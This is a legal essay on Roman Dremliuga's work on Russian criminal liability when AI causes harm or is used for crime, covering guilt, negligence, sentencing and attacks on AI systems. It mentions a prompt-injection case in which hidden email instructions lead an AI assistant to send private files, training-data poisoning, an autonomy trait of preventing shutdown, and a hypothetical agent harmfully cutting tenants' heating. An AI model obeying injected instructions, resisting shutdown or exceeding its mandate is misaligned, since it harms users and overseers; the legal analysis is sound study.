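# Roman Dremliuga on criminal liability for harm caused by or through AI

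## Why does AI pose a problem for Russian criminal law?

Roman Igorevich Dremliuga is a Russian legal scholar at the Far Eastern Federal University (FEFU) in Vladivostok who writes on cybercrime and the regulation of artificial intelligence. In his work on criminal law, he examines whom a Russian court can punish when an AI system causes harm or when somebody uses one to commit a crime. This is difficult to settle because, under Russia's definition of a crime, courts can convict only human beings, and only for harm they wanted, accepted, or at least could and should have foreseen. Dremliuga holds that AI systems act with some independence from the people who build and run them, and that nobody fully understands how some of these systems work. If he is right, a court may be able to identify serious harm and a person closely connected to it, but not the state of mind that a conviction requires.

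Dremliuga has a Candidate of Sciences degree in law, roughly equivalent to a doctorate. In 2017, when he was deputy director for development of the university's School of Law, FEFU announced that he would join a research project run by Google and an association of Pacific universities. A journal's author note lists him as a professor at FEFU's Digital Transformation Academy by November 2022, but it is unclear whether he still holds that post in 2026. His papers on AI and criminal law date from 2020 to 2023. They include *The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems* (2020), a co-written paper on guilt, and *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Purposes from Criminal Law Perspective* (2021), where he also argues that AI makes crime more dangerous. He wrote *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Collecting and Analysing Evidence* (2021) with his FEFU colleague A.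 I. Korobeev. His fullest definition of AI in English is in *Regulatory Principles of Development, Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a comparative study of Asian countries. He has also co-written papers on driverless cars, crewless ships and deepfake detection. Quick searches found nothing by him on the subject from 2024 to 2026, which is weak evidence that he has stopped publishing on it.

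### The rules on guilt

The Criminal Code is the only source of criminal offences in Russia, and Article 3 bars courts from applying it by analogy, so a judge cannot extend an existing offence to cover a new technology. The wording below follows the English translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, which includes amendments up to June 2009. Parliament has changed the Code many times since then, but apparently not the articles cited here. *Russia's Criminal Law Policy at the Present Stage* (Zvecharovsky, 2026) gives Articles 35 and 48 as its examples of basic provisions that changed between 2022 and 2025, and neither concerns guilt.

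Article 14 defines a crime as a socially dangerous act that a person commits with guilt and that the Code prohibits under threat of punishment. Russian lawyers call the first element public danger. An act can match the wording of an offence and still be too trivial to count as a crime. For example, someone who takes one apple from a market stall has taken another person's property but poses almost no danger to society.

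Under Article 19 of the Criminal Code, only a sane natural person of the required age can be the subject of a crime, meaning the person a court can hold criminally liable. The age is 16 for most offences and 14 for a list that includes murder and theft. If a guard dog mauls a visitor, a court can try the owner, but not the dog or the company whose yard it was guarding. For AI, the exclusion of companies matters as much as the exclusion of machines, because companies build most AI systems.

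The remaining rules concern what went on in the person's mind. Articles 25 and 26 divide guilt into two forms of intent and two forms of negligence, and Article 28 describes harm for which nobody is guilty. (WIPO's heading for Article 25, "Crimes Committed Negligently", is a mistranslation. The article defines intent, as Yakubovskaya, in *Which Crimes Are Intentional*, an assistant prosecutor's explanation for the public, makes clear.)

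| | What the person foresaw | Attitude to the harm | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent (Art. 25) | That harm was possible or inevitable | Wanted it | A man pushes his rival off a roof to kill him |
| Indirect intent (Art. 25) | That harm was possible | Did not want it, but knowingly allowed it or did not care | A shopkeeper burns down his shop for the insurance, knowing that a tenant sleeps upstairs |
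| Thoughtlessness, a form of negligence (Art. 26) | That harm was possible | Expected, without good reason, that it would not happen | A driver overtakes on a blind bend, trusting his reflexes |
| Carelessness, a form of negligence (Art. 26) | Nothing, although he could and should have | None | A builder leaves a pit open beside a dark path and never thinks of passers-by |
| Innocent harm (Art. 28) | Nothing, and he could not or need not have | None | A careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked lorry |

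The distinction between the last two rows, carelessness and innocent harm, will matter most in cases about AI. Carelessness requires that the person had a duty to foresee the harm and was able to foresee it. If either condition is missing, the harm is innocent. Article 5 bans "objective imputation", which is criminal liability for innocent harm, so a Russian court cannot convict somebody merely for having caused damage, however terrible. Negligence is also a narrower basis for liability than intent, because under Article 24 a negligent act is a crime only where the article on the particular offence provides for it.

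The second part of Article 28 covers only people who foresaw the harm but could not prevent it because their physical and mental capacities fell short of what extreme conditions or nervous strain demanded. An example is a climber who sees that his partner is about to fall but lacks the strength to hold the rope. An operator of a runaway machine who had too little time to react might also qualify. An operator who watched calmly for an hour, with no means of switching the system off, does not obviously fit, and a court would have to look at the earlier decision to start the system.

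### Training and programming

All of these rules depend on what a person knew, wanted or could have foreseen. Dremliuga's account of AI matters to criminal law because it also concerns these things.

Dremliuga takes from N. P. Padhy's textbook the idea that AI is a machine's ability to imitate intelligent behaviour, and from the Russian author D. I. Yakushev the idea that an intelligent system can change how it behaves, depending on both its current input and its earlier states. He finds the definition by the criminal lawyers I. R. Begishev and Z. I. Khisamova too narrow because it ties AI to imitating the brain's neural networks, which leaves out systems based on stored expert knowledge or evolutionary algorithms. His own definition, in the 2022 paper, covers any computer system or software that imitates at least one aspect of intelligent behaviour and is "more self-determined" than ordinary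 computer systems, depending less on the will of its developer or user. He adds that some such systems can learn, and that they are to some extent unpredictable and opaque even to their developers.

This definition works well enough as a description, but it is weak as a legal test because it is comparative. A system counts as AI if it is more independent than other computer systems, and Dremliuga does not say how much more. A spam filter that learns from its user's clicks would probably qualify. That vagueness does little harm in a study of regulatory principles, but a criminal court that is not allowed to reason by analogy would need a firmer boundary.

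The definition rests on a claim about how people make these systems. Lawyers usually think of AI development as programming, but Dremliuga calls this simply wrong for neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rule that the computer follows. *Artificial Intelligence as a Social Regulator* (Dremliuga and Koshel, 2018) gives the example of a website that rejects weak passwords by checking them against a minimum length the operator set in advance. A neural network has no such written rule at its core, only a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers choose its general structure and give it examples or let it practise, and an automatic procedure keeps changing the numbers until the results improve. Dremliuga describes the programmer's part as designing the structure, running tests and checking the results.

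His main illustration is the board game Go, which has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so no program can win by working through them all. DeepMind's system learned by playing 29 million games against itself, and nobody wrote down the strategy it ended up with. He credits this system with beating the human champions, but earlier versions, which had also learned from human games, did that. The self-taught system then beat those versions, so this mistake doesn't affect his point.

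From this he concludes that people can predict a network's behaviour only with some probability. A trained network does fixed arithmetic, and many networks will give the same answer to the same input every time. But people can't be certain beforehand how a network will respond to inputs that nobody has tried, and there is no complete list of inputs to try in an open environment such as a city street.

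Dremliuga uses this argument against three Russian colleagues. A. A. Vasiliev and Zh. I. Ibragimov wrote in 2019 that a human being fully determines a robot's algorithm, even if the robot has a self-learning neural network. In 2020 Vasiliev and Yu. V. Pechatnova treated programming errors and their consequences as the most important question for the law, and in the 2021 article Dremliuga reads them as placing all responsibility on the developer. He objects that they miss what separates modern AI from older software. An example from his work with Koshel supports him. An American tool that helped judges estimate the risk of reoffending learned from past cases and rated Black defendants as high-risk more often. Some studies found that its mistakes tended to favour white defendants. A lawyer who searched the program for a faulty line of code might well find none, because the problem came from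 the data.

People can still be negligent when a system is trained rather than programmed, because they choose the data, the goal of the training, the tests and when to release the system. A conviction for negligence does not require that anyone predicted the particular accident, since Article 26 refers to foreseeing the *possibility* of harmful consequences. A developer who knows that a system misreads one road sign in ten thousand has foreseen that possibility, even without knowing which sign it will misread. In 2021, Dremliuga concluded only that training makes it less appropriate to hold the programmer liable, not that it rules liability out.

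### Autonomy and opacity

Autonomy, in Dremliuga's use, is the ability of an AI system to act and make decisions independently of a human being. He borrows a more detailed breakdown from the legal scholars I. V. Ponkin and A. I. Redkina, who list five elements:

- independence in learning and in reaching decisions;
- the ability to take in information and adapt to it;
- the ability to move and to act physically on the world;
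- control over its own switching on and off, which may include preventing others from switching it off;
- an independent supply of energy.

Few systems have all five elements, and some elements matter much more than others to a criminal court. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own charging station has some independence in energy and movement, but this creates no difficulty in determining guilt. The difficulty comes from the first element, and not all of Dremliuga's examples involve it. In one, a drone carries drugs to coordinates that a smuggler typed in. The drone flies without a pilot, but the smuggler chose the cargo and the destination, so proving his intent is no harder than if he had used a courier.

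Some foreign scholars have concluded that AI itself should stand trial because it is autonomous. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, proposed permanent erasure in place of the death penalty and a period of disconnection in place of prison. Dremliuga rejects this for Russia. He thinks it is possible only in countries whose criminal law widely accepts liability without guilt, and he points out that Article 5 of the Russian Criminal Code bans such liability, known as objective imputation. His conclusion is sound, but Article 19 supports it more directly. It limits criminal liability to natural persons, so the question of an AI system's guilt doesn't arise under the present Code.

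Opacity is a separate problem from who controls an autonomous system. It concerns who can find out why the system acted as it did, and Dremliuga follows the sociologist Jenna Burrell in naming three sources. The first is secrecy, because the law protects the algorithm, the source code or the trained network as intellectual property or as a state secret. The second is the need for expertise, since few people could read the code even if it were open to everyone, and those who can are expensive and in demand. The third is complexity beyond human understanding, in systems that may handle trillions of items in a space of a thousand dimensions. Dremliuga calls this third source insurmountable in a certain sense, and expects the gap between human minds and AI systems to keep growing.

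The differences between them matter considerably in a criminal trial. A legislator can give courts access to secret code, and a court with enough money can hire an expert. Neither remedy helps much with complexity because, as Dremliuga observes, an expert can explain only the main characteristics of how a complex system works. But a court does not always need to know how the system works internally. To judge whether a developer could have foreseen an accident, it may be enough to know how the system behaved in testing and what the developer was told about earlier failures. Opacity is the greatest problem when such records are missing or when the system did something unlike anything seen before.

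Dremliuga developed this account before today's AI agents arrived. These agents take a goal in ordinary language, then choose and carry out many steps towards it. They fit his description of autonomy better than his drone example does, because the user may set only the goal and leave the means to the system. They fit the contrast between training and programming less neatly, because developers train the underlying network, but they and their customers also steer an agent with written instructions and decide which accounts, files and tools it may use. A prosecutor who reads those instructions and permissions will not learn why the agent took a particular step, but can learn what the user asked for and what risks the operator chose to run. This evidence is relevant because the Code's rules on guilt concern the user and the operator.

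## Who is guilty when an AI system causes harm?

Dremliuga's most direct treatment of guilt is *The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems*, written with Prisekina. They conclude that the present rules fail when somebody uses AI as the tool of a crime, and that both intentional and negligent offences pose problems. The paper's abstract states these conclusions but gives very little of the argument for them. Dremliuga argues for much the same view at greater length in a chapter he wrote alone for Kokuryo, Maracke and Walsh's *AI for Everyone* (2020), the book that came out of the Google-funded project. One section of the chapter has almost the same title as the paper, but his reasoning there may differ from the argument he made with Prisekina.

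### Intent

According to the abstract, an AI system has, in some sense, its "own designed cognition and will". Dremliuga and Prisekina conclude from this that courts can't rely on the traditional approach to intentional crimes, which is to infer intent from the offender's actions.

Lawyers in many countries divide guilt into what a person knew and what he wanted. Dremliuga thinks an autonomous system's characteristics must affect how guilty the person behind it is, because the system also takes in information, pursues goals and controls its own actions. He calls AI a "gun" with its own cognition and will, and compares it with a pistol. Almost any adult knows what will happen if he points a pistol at somebody and pulls the trigger, so a court can infer intent even if he denies it. But if someone gives an order to a system that understands speech and learns from its surroundings, and it kills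 a bystander as a side effect, Dremliuga suggests that the person who gave the order would probably escape liability, because he could not foresee the death, did not pull a trigger and did not choose a target.

Dremliuga is right about the evidence. A murderer and an innocent customer might give a machine the same order, so the order alone is weaker evidence of intent than pulling a trigger. But this does not show that the legal concept of intent has failed, because Article 25 concerns the human's state of mind and does not require the tool to be passive. Under Article 33, an adult who uses a child below the age of liability to commit a crime is himself the perpetrator. If the child's real will does not cancel the adult's intent, it is hard to see why a machine's "will" should. A court could not extend Article 33 to machines, since it refers to using other people, but it has no need to, because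 a machine is already a tool.

A person who sets a goal and accepts any means of reaching it may have indirect intent. Suppose a landlord in Vladivostok lets an AI agent run the heating in his building. In January he tells it to get the last tenants out by the end of the month, by any means. The agent turns off the heating, and an elderly tenant dies of cold. The landlord did not choose the means, but if he realised that the agent might do something like this and did not care whether anybody died, a court could convict him of murder.

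If he only asks the agent to reduce the heating bill, and it cuts off the heating to a flat that a broken sensor shows as empty, he is careless at most. He again set no limits, but it never occurred to him that anyone might freeze. Accepting any means therefore amounts to indirect intent only when the person foresaw that the means might include harm of the relevant kind. He does not have to foresee the details. Russian textbooks recognise "unspecified" intent, where an offender foresees harm without knowing how serious it will be and is liable for whatever harm results.

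This greatly weakens Dremliuga's side-effect case. If the person giving the order could not have foreseen a death, acquittal is the correct result under the Code. If he could and should have foreseen it, he may still be guilty of causing death by negligence under Article 109.

Dremliuga's argument is stronger for offences that require a particular purpose, because indirect intent is not enough for those. In his example, a commander orders a military robot to eliminate all enemy combatants, but the robot has inherited human biases and targets one race more than others. Dremliuga says that nobody would be liable for genocide, since it requires an intent to destroy a group and has no negligent form. He slightly overstates the problem if he means that nobody would be liable at all, because other charges would remain open if the robot killed people whom the law of war protects. The commander also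 did not want to destroy a racial group, so it would be odd to call him guilty of genocide. The law may lack a lesser offence that matches what he did wrong, which was to deploy a weapon without checking how it selected targets. The Croatian criminal lawyer Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes such an offence, the negligent deployment of autonomous weapons.

Dremliuga's other main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and began to publish pro-Nazi phrases. He doubts that Microsoft meant to build a system that insulted people, or that a user who asked Tay a question foresaw an insulting answer, and he concludes that nobody is culpable. This leaves out the users who taught Tay the phrases. Anyone who fed it Nazi slogans to make it repeat them foresaw and wanted the result, whether or not publishing the phrases was a crime. Later in the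 chapter, he considers a person who deliberately interferes with a system's learning and asks how the law should divide liability between that person and the programmer, but he doesn't answer the question.

Dremliuga's underlying worry remains. According to Just Security, an American website on law and security, criminal law traditionally holds the operator of a technology responsible, but this approach is harder to apply to agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It is still unclear how prosecutors and courts will respond.

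### Negligence and the two extremes

For negligence, Dremliuga and Prisekina turn from the user to the developer, whom they treat as able to anticipate and influence the harm. They argue that the social consequences would be very bad if developers were free of any criminal liability for their products, and also bad if developers had to take into account every harm a product could possibly cause. They conclude that lawmakers and courts should find a balance.

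Dremliuga argues in his chapter that a developer who faced only civil claims would keep selling a dangerous product as long as the revenue exceeded the compensation. He also argues that if developers were liable for everything, fewer people would work on AI legally, because nobody could predict the legal risk. The revenue argument is good, but it is about companies, which Russian criminal law can't punish. Prosecuting an engineer changes the company's calculations only indirectly.

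Dremliuga writes in the chapter that the balance will take time to find, and neither the chapter nor the abstract defines it. He asks legislators for new criteria of guilt that take account of AI's own cognition and will, and that avoid both letting the person in charge off too lightly and convicting an innocent person. He does not propose wording for these criteria, and says each country would have to fit them to its own legal tradition.

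Russia's Criminal Code does not exempt developers, but it does not make them answerable for every possible harm either, because Article 26 limits carelessness to what a person should and could have foreseen. That test is hard to apply to a technology with few settled practices. Dremliuga approaches the problem through the US Model Penal Code, which defines negligence as a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. He argues that AI develops too quickly for anyone to set a standard of care. That seems too pessimistic. Medicine also changes quickly, and courts judge a doctor by what doctors knew at the time. Some duties, such as keeping records of tests, investigating reported failures and being able to withdraw a faulty version, do not depend on the latest technique.

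He also doubts that manufacturers' usual defences, such as compliance with industry standards, will work for AI. He imagines a child who runs out in front of a self-driving car. The car can avoid the child only by crossing into the oncoming lane, which breaks the traffic rules. If criminal liability depended on following standards, the manufacturer would be guilty if the car saved the child but not if it killed the child.

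The dilemma is less serious in Russia than he suggests. Article 264, the main offence for serious road accidents, applies only if someone is gravely injured or killed, so breaking the rules without hurting anybody is not a crime under it. If the car did injure an oncoming driver, Article 39 excuses harm done to avert a greater danger when there was no other way to avert it. His example is better evidence against treating compliance as a complete defence, since a manufacturer might follow every rule while knowing that its car handles such situations badly.

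Another defence is that the manufacturer warned the customer. Dremliuga points out that it is hard to write a warning for a system that keeps learning after the sale, because it may acquire risks that nobody knew about when the manual was printed. He does not make the simpler objection that a warning in the manual reaches the buyer but probably not the person whom a driverless car runs over.

A Council of Europe discussion paper is more lenient to developers, proposing that a person may not be guilty if the risks were unknown or totally unforeseeable given the generally acknowledged state of the art. Its example, a useful chatbot that gives false and perhaps defamatory information once in 10,000 uses, does not fit this principle, because a developer who knows the error rate has foreseen the errors. If he deserves to escape punishment, it is because the benefit justified the risk. Russian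 law has a separate rule for justified risk, Article 41, under which harm is not a crime if the risk was taken for a socially useful aim, there was no safer way to achieve that aim, and the person took sufficient precautions. The rule does not protect anyone who knowingly endangered the lives of many people, so it might help the maker of a medical chatbot more than the maker of a fleet of cars.

The argument about training in Dremliuga's 2021 article is compatible with the 2020 paper, which also rejected making developers answerable for everything, but the emphasis is different. The 2020 paper treats the developer as the person who can anticipate harm and calls him probably the "really liable person". The 2021 article gives a reason to treat developers more leniently, but doesn't say how much more leniently or who should answer for the harm in their place.

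The two papers are less consistent on malicious users. In 2020, Dremliuga and Prisekina argued that AI upsets the way courts establish intent. In 2021, Dremliuga described a criminal who trains a system, starts it and then enjoys the results without further effort, and he didn't suggest that this person's intent would be hard to establish. The later view is more convincing, because someone who trains a program on thousands of successful scam letters leaves better evidence of intent than most fraudsters do.

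### A delivery drone kills a pedestrian

The following case is invented, and Dremliuga does not discuss it. An engineer trains a delivery drone and rewards it for speed. Another company buys the drone, and a manager there supervises its flights. The drone keeps learning from its deliveries and starts flying at head height through a pedestrian underpass, which saves forty seconds. One evening it hits and kills a woman there.

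The relevant offences are murder (Article 105) and causing death by negligence (Article 109).

| Person | What the person foresaw or could have foreseen | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Saw the drone fly at people in tests, realised that it might kill somebody and released it without caring | Indirect intent (Art. 25): murder |
| Engineer | Saw the same tests but assumed, without checking, that the sensors would stop the drone in time | Thoughtlessness (Art. 26): death by negligence |
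| Engineer | Never thought about flights near people, although a competent engineer would have tested them | Carelessness (Art. 26): death by negligence |
| Engineer | Tested such flights thoroughly and set a minimum height, but the drone misjudged its height underground in a way that no known test would have revealed | Innocent harm (Art. 28) |
| Manager | Read reports of near misses in the underpass and let the flights continue, trusting to luck | Thoughtlessness (Art. 26): death by negligence |
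| Manager | Had a duty to read the reports and never opened them | Carelessness (Art. 26): death by negligence |
| Manager | Received no reports and had no reason to suspect a problem | Innocent harm (Art. 28) |
| Malicious user | Placed orders that taught the drone to use the underpass when his enemy walked there, in order to kill her | Direct intent (Art. 25): murder |
| Malicious user | Taught the drone to fly low for fun, knew that it might kill somebody and did not care | Indirect intent (Art. 25): murder |
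| Malicious user | Covered a sensor to steal a parcel and had no way of knowing that the drone would learn a new route from that flight | Innocent harm as to the death, but still liable for the theft |

The malicious user is the easiest case if the police can find him and reconstruct what he did. His intent is the same when a drone works out its own route, since he was counting on it to do so.

His guilt does not necessarily clear the others. The Council of Europe paper includes the principle that a new event can break the causal connection between a defendant's act and the harm. The engineer's lawyer would argue that the tampering broke that connection. The prosecutor might reply that the engineer let any customer retrain the drone by placing orders, and should have foreseen that somebody would abuse this. A court could then have to decide whether the engineer's carelessness was still a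 cause of the death.

The distinction between indirect intent and thoughtlessness is harder to apply, because it depends on whether the engineer was counting on something to prevent the death. This may be easy to claim about a trained system, since such systems often improve with practice and she could say she expected the drone to do so. A court would have to decide whether she really relied on this or thought of it only after her arrest.

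There is a liability gap when the engineer's last row and the manager's last row are both true and there is no malicious user. People built and ran the machine that killed the woman, but none of them is guilty. Russian law treats a careful driver who hits a child in the same way. The woman's family can still get compensation, because Article 1079 of the Civil Code makes those who run especially dangerous activities pay for the harm they cause regardless of fault. The gap should also narrow after the first accident, since everybody who hears of it can foresee another of the same kind. A system that keeps learning is different because its next failure may be of a new kind.

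A more troubling gap can open when the information needed to foresee an accident is split between people. Suppose the engineer knows that the drone will take almost any risk to save time, but has never heard of the underpass. The manager knows about the underpass, but has the engineer's written assurance that the drone keeps away from people. Either would have foreseen the accident with the other's information, but a court can't add their knowledge together. Article 32 limits complicity to intentional participation in an intentional crime, so the court must judge negligent people separately, and it can't try the companies at all. Each person may be able to show that the danger was not foreseeable from their position, though a prosecutor could still argue that one of them had a duty to ask. This gap comes more from how companies divide work than from any "will" in the machine, and Dremliuga's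 account of AI's cognition does not help with it.

### Driverless cars and crewless ships

Dremliuga has written about vehicles that could give rise to such court cases, but mostly about how they are regulated. Gavrilov and Dremliuga (2020) examine crewless ships under the international law of the sea, starting from the 1982 UN Convention. His 2020 paper with A. V. Kripakova and A. A. Yakovenko covers American rules on testing and using driverless vehicles. Neither paper is a study of guilt under the Russian Criminal Code.

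His work on criminal law says little about those who deploy autonomous vehicles, such as shipowners or taxi companies. The chapter treats the case of a self-driving car that meets a child as a problem for the manufacturer. In discussing terrorists who might reprogram a car or drone, he says that developers must secure their vehicles against intrusion. He adds that developers, the people who train the systems, or others in charge of the systems' conduct must sometimes share liability for the results of a crime. A fleet operator could be one of these "others", but he doesn't say what an operator would have to do, or fail to do, to be guilty.

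In the chapter, Dremliuga asks whether the state should license dangerous AI systems as it does cars and weapons, with criminal liability for the most serious breaches of the rules. He is worried about combinations that existing rules miss, such as a lawfully owned gun mounted on a drone that obeys every flight regulation. Although this is not his reason for proposing it, licensing would also help establish when operators are at fault, because a licence could list duties such as reviewing near misses each week. The manager in the drone case could then hardly deny that he should have read the reports.

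Ordinary road accidents raise a more basic problem, because Article 264 applies to a person driving a vehicle. When nobody is at the wheel, a court must decide whether a remote supervisor counts as the driver or whether to apply the general offence of causing death by negligence instead. Dremliuga does not discuss this in the chapter or the 2021 article.

Experience elsewhere suggests that prosecutors may find it easier to pursue the person nearest the vehicle. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the criminal investigation into the company ended in March 2019 without charges against it. The legal scholar Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, treats the case as typical of a tendency to look for responsibility among users of autonomous vehicles rather than programmers. Singapore, France and the United Kingdom have developed special models of criminal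 liability for harm caused by AI. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares how these models apply to automated vehicles.

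## Should crimes committed with AI, or against it, be punished more severely?

Someone who deliberately uses AI to commit a crime usually has the intent required for a conviction, so the main question is how severe the sentence should be. Dremliuga argues in his 2021 article that courts should punish such a crime more severely than the same crime without AI, because AI increases its public danger. This reason is relevant under Russian law, since Article 60 of the Criminal Code requires courts to consider the nature and degree of a crime's public danger when they choose a sentence.

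### The argument from public danger

Dremliuga first argues that AI puts distance between offender and victim. The offender never has to meet the victim, so he feels safe while committing the crime. AI also lets him stay anonymous or pose as someone else, which helps him escape both the courts and public condemnation.

The next part of the argument concerns cost and scale. Its main example is the "Nigerian letter", in which a fraudster promises a share of a fortune and then asks for fees. Sending everybody the same letter works badly, because the public soon hears about the trick and the text takes no account of the reader's language, culture or weaknesses. An AI system could look up what each person has published online, then ask a dog lover for money to help dogs and a climate campaigner for money for a protest. It could also adjust its style to suit the replies.

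Finally, Dremliuga argues that AI is better than people at some skills a criminal needs, such as psychological profiling, and that it makes up for the offender's lack of expertise. Earlier in the article he cites research in which a neural network judged sexual orientation from five dating-site photographs with more than 90% accuracy. That figure was for men, and the network only had to pick which of two men was gay, which is much easier than picking out one person from a crowd.

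Dremliuga gives each of his two real cases one sentence and does not compare either with an ordinary fraud. He says that fraudsters have used programs that imitate a particular person's voice, and his reference list includes a 2019 report that criminals copied a chief executive's voice and stole 220,000 euros. He also cites a report on the theft of $76 million with deepfakes, which he describes as a deception of "smart" payment systems.

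The distance argument is the weakest. A phone scammer who pretends to work for a pensioner's bank never meets the victim either, and can hide his name without AI. Dremliuga also gives no figures on whether offenders who use AI are harder to catch. The argument works better for terrorism. He points out that a person recruited to drive a car into a crowd may lose his nerve or go to the police, and that a self-driving car would do neither. Using one therefore removes a real chance that the attack will be abandoned or prevented.

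The argument about letters is stronger because older tools could not write convincingly to thousands of people about their own lives at almost no cost. In 2021, AI's ability to do this was mostly a prediction, but now anyone with a chatbot can do it.

Other Russian lawyers describe similar dangers. Sinelshchikov, in *On the Issue of the Absence of Criminal Law Regulation* (2022), emphasises that the software spreads easily and that its users are likely to remain anonymous. Danilenko (2023), in an article with the same Russian title as Dremliuga's, lists wide geographical reach, the offender's physical safety and the difficulty of detection.

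### What Dremliuga proposes

Dremliuga proposes two changes to the Code, but no new offence. The first would add "commission of a crime by means of artificial intelligence systems" to the aggravating circumstances in Article 63. The second would add a qualifying feature with almost the same wording to the computer crimes in Chapter 28.

The law on selling drugs shows how these measures differ, because parliament has already made internet use a qualifying feature there. Under Article 228.1, selling a small quantity carries four to eight years in prison. If the seller uses the internet, the second part of the article applies, and the range becomes five to twelve years.

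If parliament had instead made use of the internet an aggravating circumstance, the range would have stayed at four to eight years, and the judge would have had a reason to choose a sentence nearer eight. Under Article 62, an offender who turns himself in and helps the investigators can normally receive no more than two-thirds of the maximum, which here is five years and four months. A single aggravating circumstance removes that limit, so the judge could have imposed the full eight years.

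A new offence is useful when the act is not yet a crime. Suppose a man trains a program to write scam letters and the police arrest him before he sends any. He may have committed no crime, because Article 30 punishes preparation only for grave and especially grave crimes, and small frauds are neither. Neither of Dremliuga's changes would affect him, because both apply only to someone already guilty of another offence. Mosechkin (2025) proposes making it a crime to create AI for criminal purposes.

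Dremliuga's two changes do not fit his examples very well. Fraud, drug trafficking and terrorism are outside Chapter 28, so only the aggravating circumstance would apply to them. The qualifying feature, which is the stronger measure, would apply to hacking, but he says much less about that. A court could not apply both changes in a hacking case, since Article 63 forbids it to count a fact again if it is already a feature of the offence. Mosechkin also wants qualifying features for the use of AI, but does not confine them to computer crime.

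### Is a special rule necessary?

One objection is that the existing offences are enough. Article 159 covers fraud by any method of deception, and its heaviest penalty, up to ten years in prison, applies when the offender takes more than a million roubles. The 220,000 euros taken in the voice-cloning case were worth many times that, so a Russian court could have passed a severe sentence without any rule about AI.

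Courts can also already give AI some weight in sentencing. The list in Article 63 is closed, so a judge cannot add a new aggravating circumstance, but under Article 60 the method of a crime is part of its public danger. The list also includes "specially manufactured technical means", which might cover a program built to imitate a victim's relatives, though not an ordinary commercial chatbot. The gap Dremliuga wants to fill is therefore fairly narrow, consisting mainly of crimes in which a widely available system made the offence considerably worse and the amount stolen does not already lead to a heavy sentence.

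A second objection is that the phrase "by means of artificial intelligence systems" is too vague. Dremliuga's own comparative definition of AI is too loose to settle which systems count. Russian legislation does not help much, since it defines AI merely as a set of technologies, as Zharova notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on computer fraud.

The words "by means of" cause as much trouble as the definition. A burglar may use a navigation app to find the house, and a blackmailer may use a chatbot to correct his spelling. Both have used AI, but neither crime is more dangerous as a result. Judges cannot be relied on to ignore such cases. For offences in which use of the internet is a qualifying feature, the Supreme Court told courts in 2022 to apply the feature if the offender used a network for even one of the deliberate acts that made up the crime or prepared for it. If judges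 read Dremliuga's wording in the same way, the burglar's app would count. As companies build AI into phones, search engines and word processors, the rule would apply to more and more crimes, until it no longer separated the worse ones from the rest.

These objections apply more to the wording than to the idea. Parliament could limit the rule to cases where AI substantially increased the number of victims or the harm done to them, or made the offender much harder to identify. Artem Sheikin, a member of the upper house, suggested something similar in September 2026, when Parlamentskaya Gazeta asked him about slander. He accepted that deliberately using AI to increase the scale of a crime could count against the offender, but wanted the law to state the conditions precisely. This narrower rule fits Dremliuga's reasons better than his own wording does, because scale is the most convincing of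 them.

Mosechkin argues for stricter law on broader grounds. He says that crimes involving AI can do great harm on a large scale, that they are becoming more common and that many are never discovered. He also cites opinion surveys and official documents as evidence that the public wants stronger protection. But if most offenders are never found, longer sentences may not deter many people. Andrei Knyazev, a Moscow defence lawyer, told Vesti in July 2026 that treating AI as an aggravating circumstance would probably help, but that specialised police units would help more. He added that many offenders are abroad.

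### Attacks on AI systems

An AI system can also be the target of a crime, as Dremliuga and Korobeev discuss in *Criminal Infringement on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). The table below uses invented cases, not ones from their article, to show the scope of the offences in Articles 272 to 274.1.

Article 272 punishes unlawful access to protected computer information if it leads to the destruction, blocking, modification or copying of that information. Article 273 covers malicious programs, and Article 274 covers people who break the rules for operating computer systems and cause major damage. Article 274.1 protects critical information infrastructure, such as the computers that run power grids, banks and hospitals.

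| Attack | Likely position under the present Code |
|---|---|
| A competitor breaks into a company's server and copies its trained model | Art. 272, because unlawful access led to copying |
| A dismissed employee logs in with an old password and changes the examples from which a medical system learns | Art. 272, because unlawful access led to modification |
| A programmer writes a virus that corrupts AI models | Art. 273, even if he never releases it |
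| An engineer ignores the operating rules and wipes the data of an AI system, which costs its owner millions of roubles | Art. 274 |
| A hacker disables an AI system that balances a power grid | Art. 274.1 |
| A fraudster hides instructions in an email, and the recipient's AI assistant obeys them and sends him private files | Probably Art. 272, because he obtained the files without consent |
| Teenagers put stickers on a road sign so that driverless cars misread it | None of these articles |
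| An activist publishes thousands of false web pages, knowing that a developer will train a chatbot on them | Probably none of these articles |

The last two attacks fall outside Article 272 because nobody gains access to protected information. The Supreme Court's 2022 guidance describes unlawful access as obtaining or using such information without the consent of its holder. The teenagers only change what a camera captures. The activist changes the chatbot, and a prosecutor might call that modification, but he published his pages openly and the developer chose to collect them.

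Mosechkin also finds that the Code does not fully cover adversarial attacks, in which somebody designs an input to make a system go wrong, or the sabotage of a system's training. He proposes adding special offences to Chapter 28 to protect AI and renaming the chapter to mention AI.

The gap is smaller than it looks. If the teenagers wanted to cause a fatal crash, they are guilty of murder or attempted murder, whatever the rules on computer crime. If they were only playing and somebody died, a court could consider a charge of causing death by negligence. The Code is hardest to apply to people who make a system unreliable without intending any particular harm and are caught before an accident happens.

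A new offence of "interfering with the operation of AI" would need careful limits. Without them, it could criminalise security researchers who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, artists who alter their pictures so that companies cannot usefully train on them, and people who wear patterned clothes or make-up to confuse face recognition.

Dremliuga's 2021 wording would not bring a heavier sentence for an attack on AI than for an attack on other software, since it covers crimes committed by means of AI, not crimes against it. There is also little reason to treat every AI system alike. Corrupting the system that chooses opponents in a video game is much less serious than corrupting one that sets doses in a hospital, and corrupting the hospital system would be just as serious if it were ordinary software. Article 274.1 already sets heavier penalties according to what the computer is for.

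### China's rules on deepfakes

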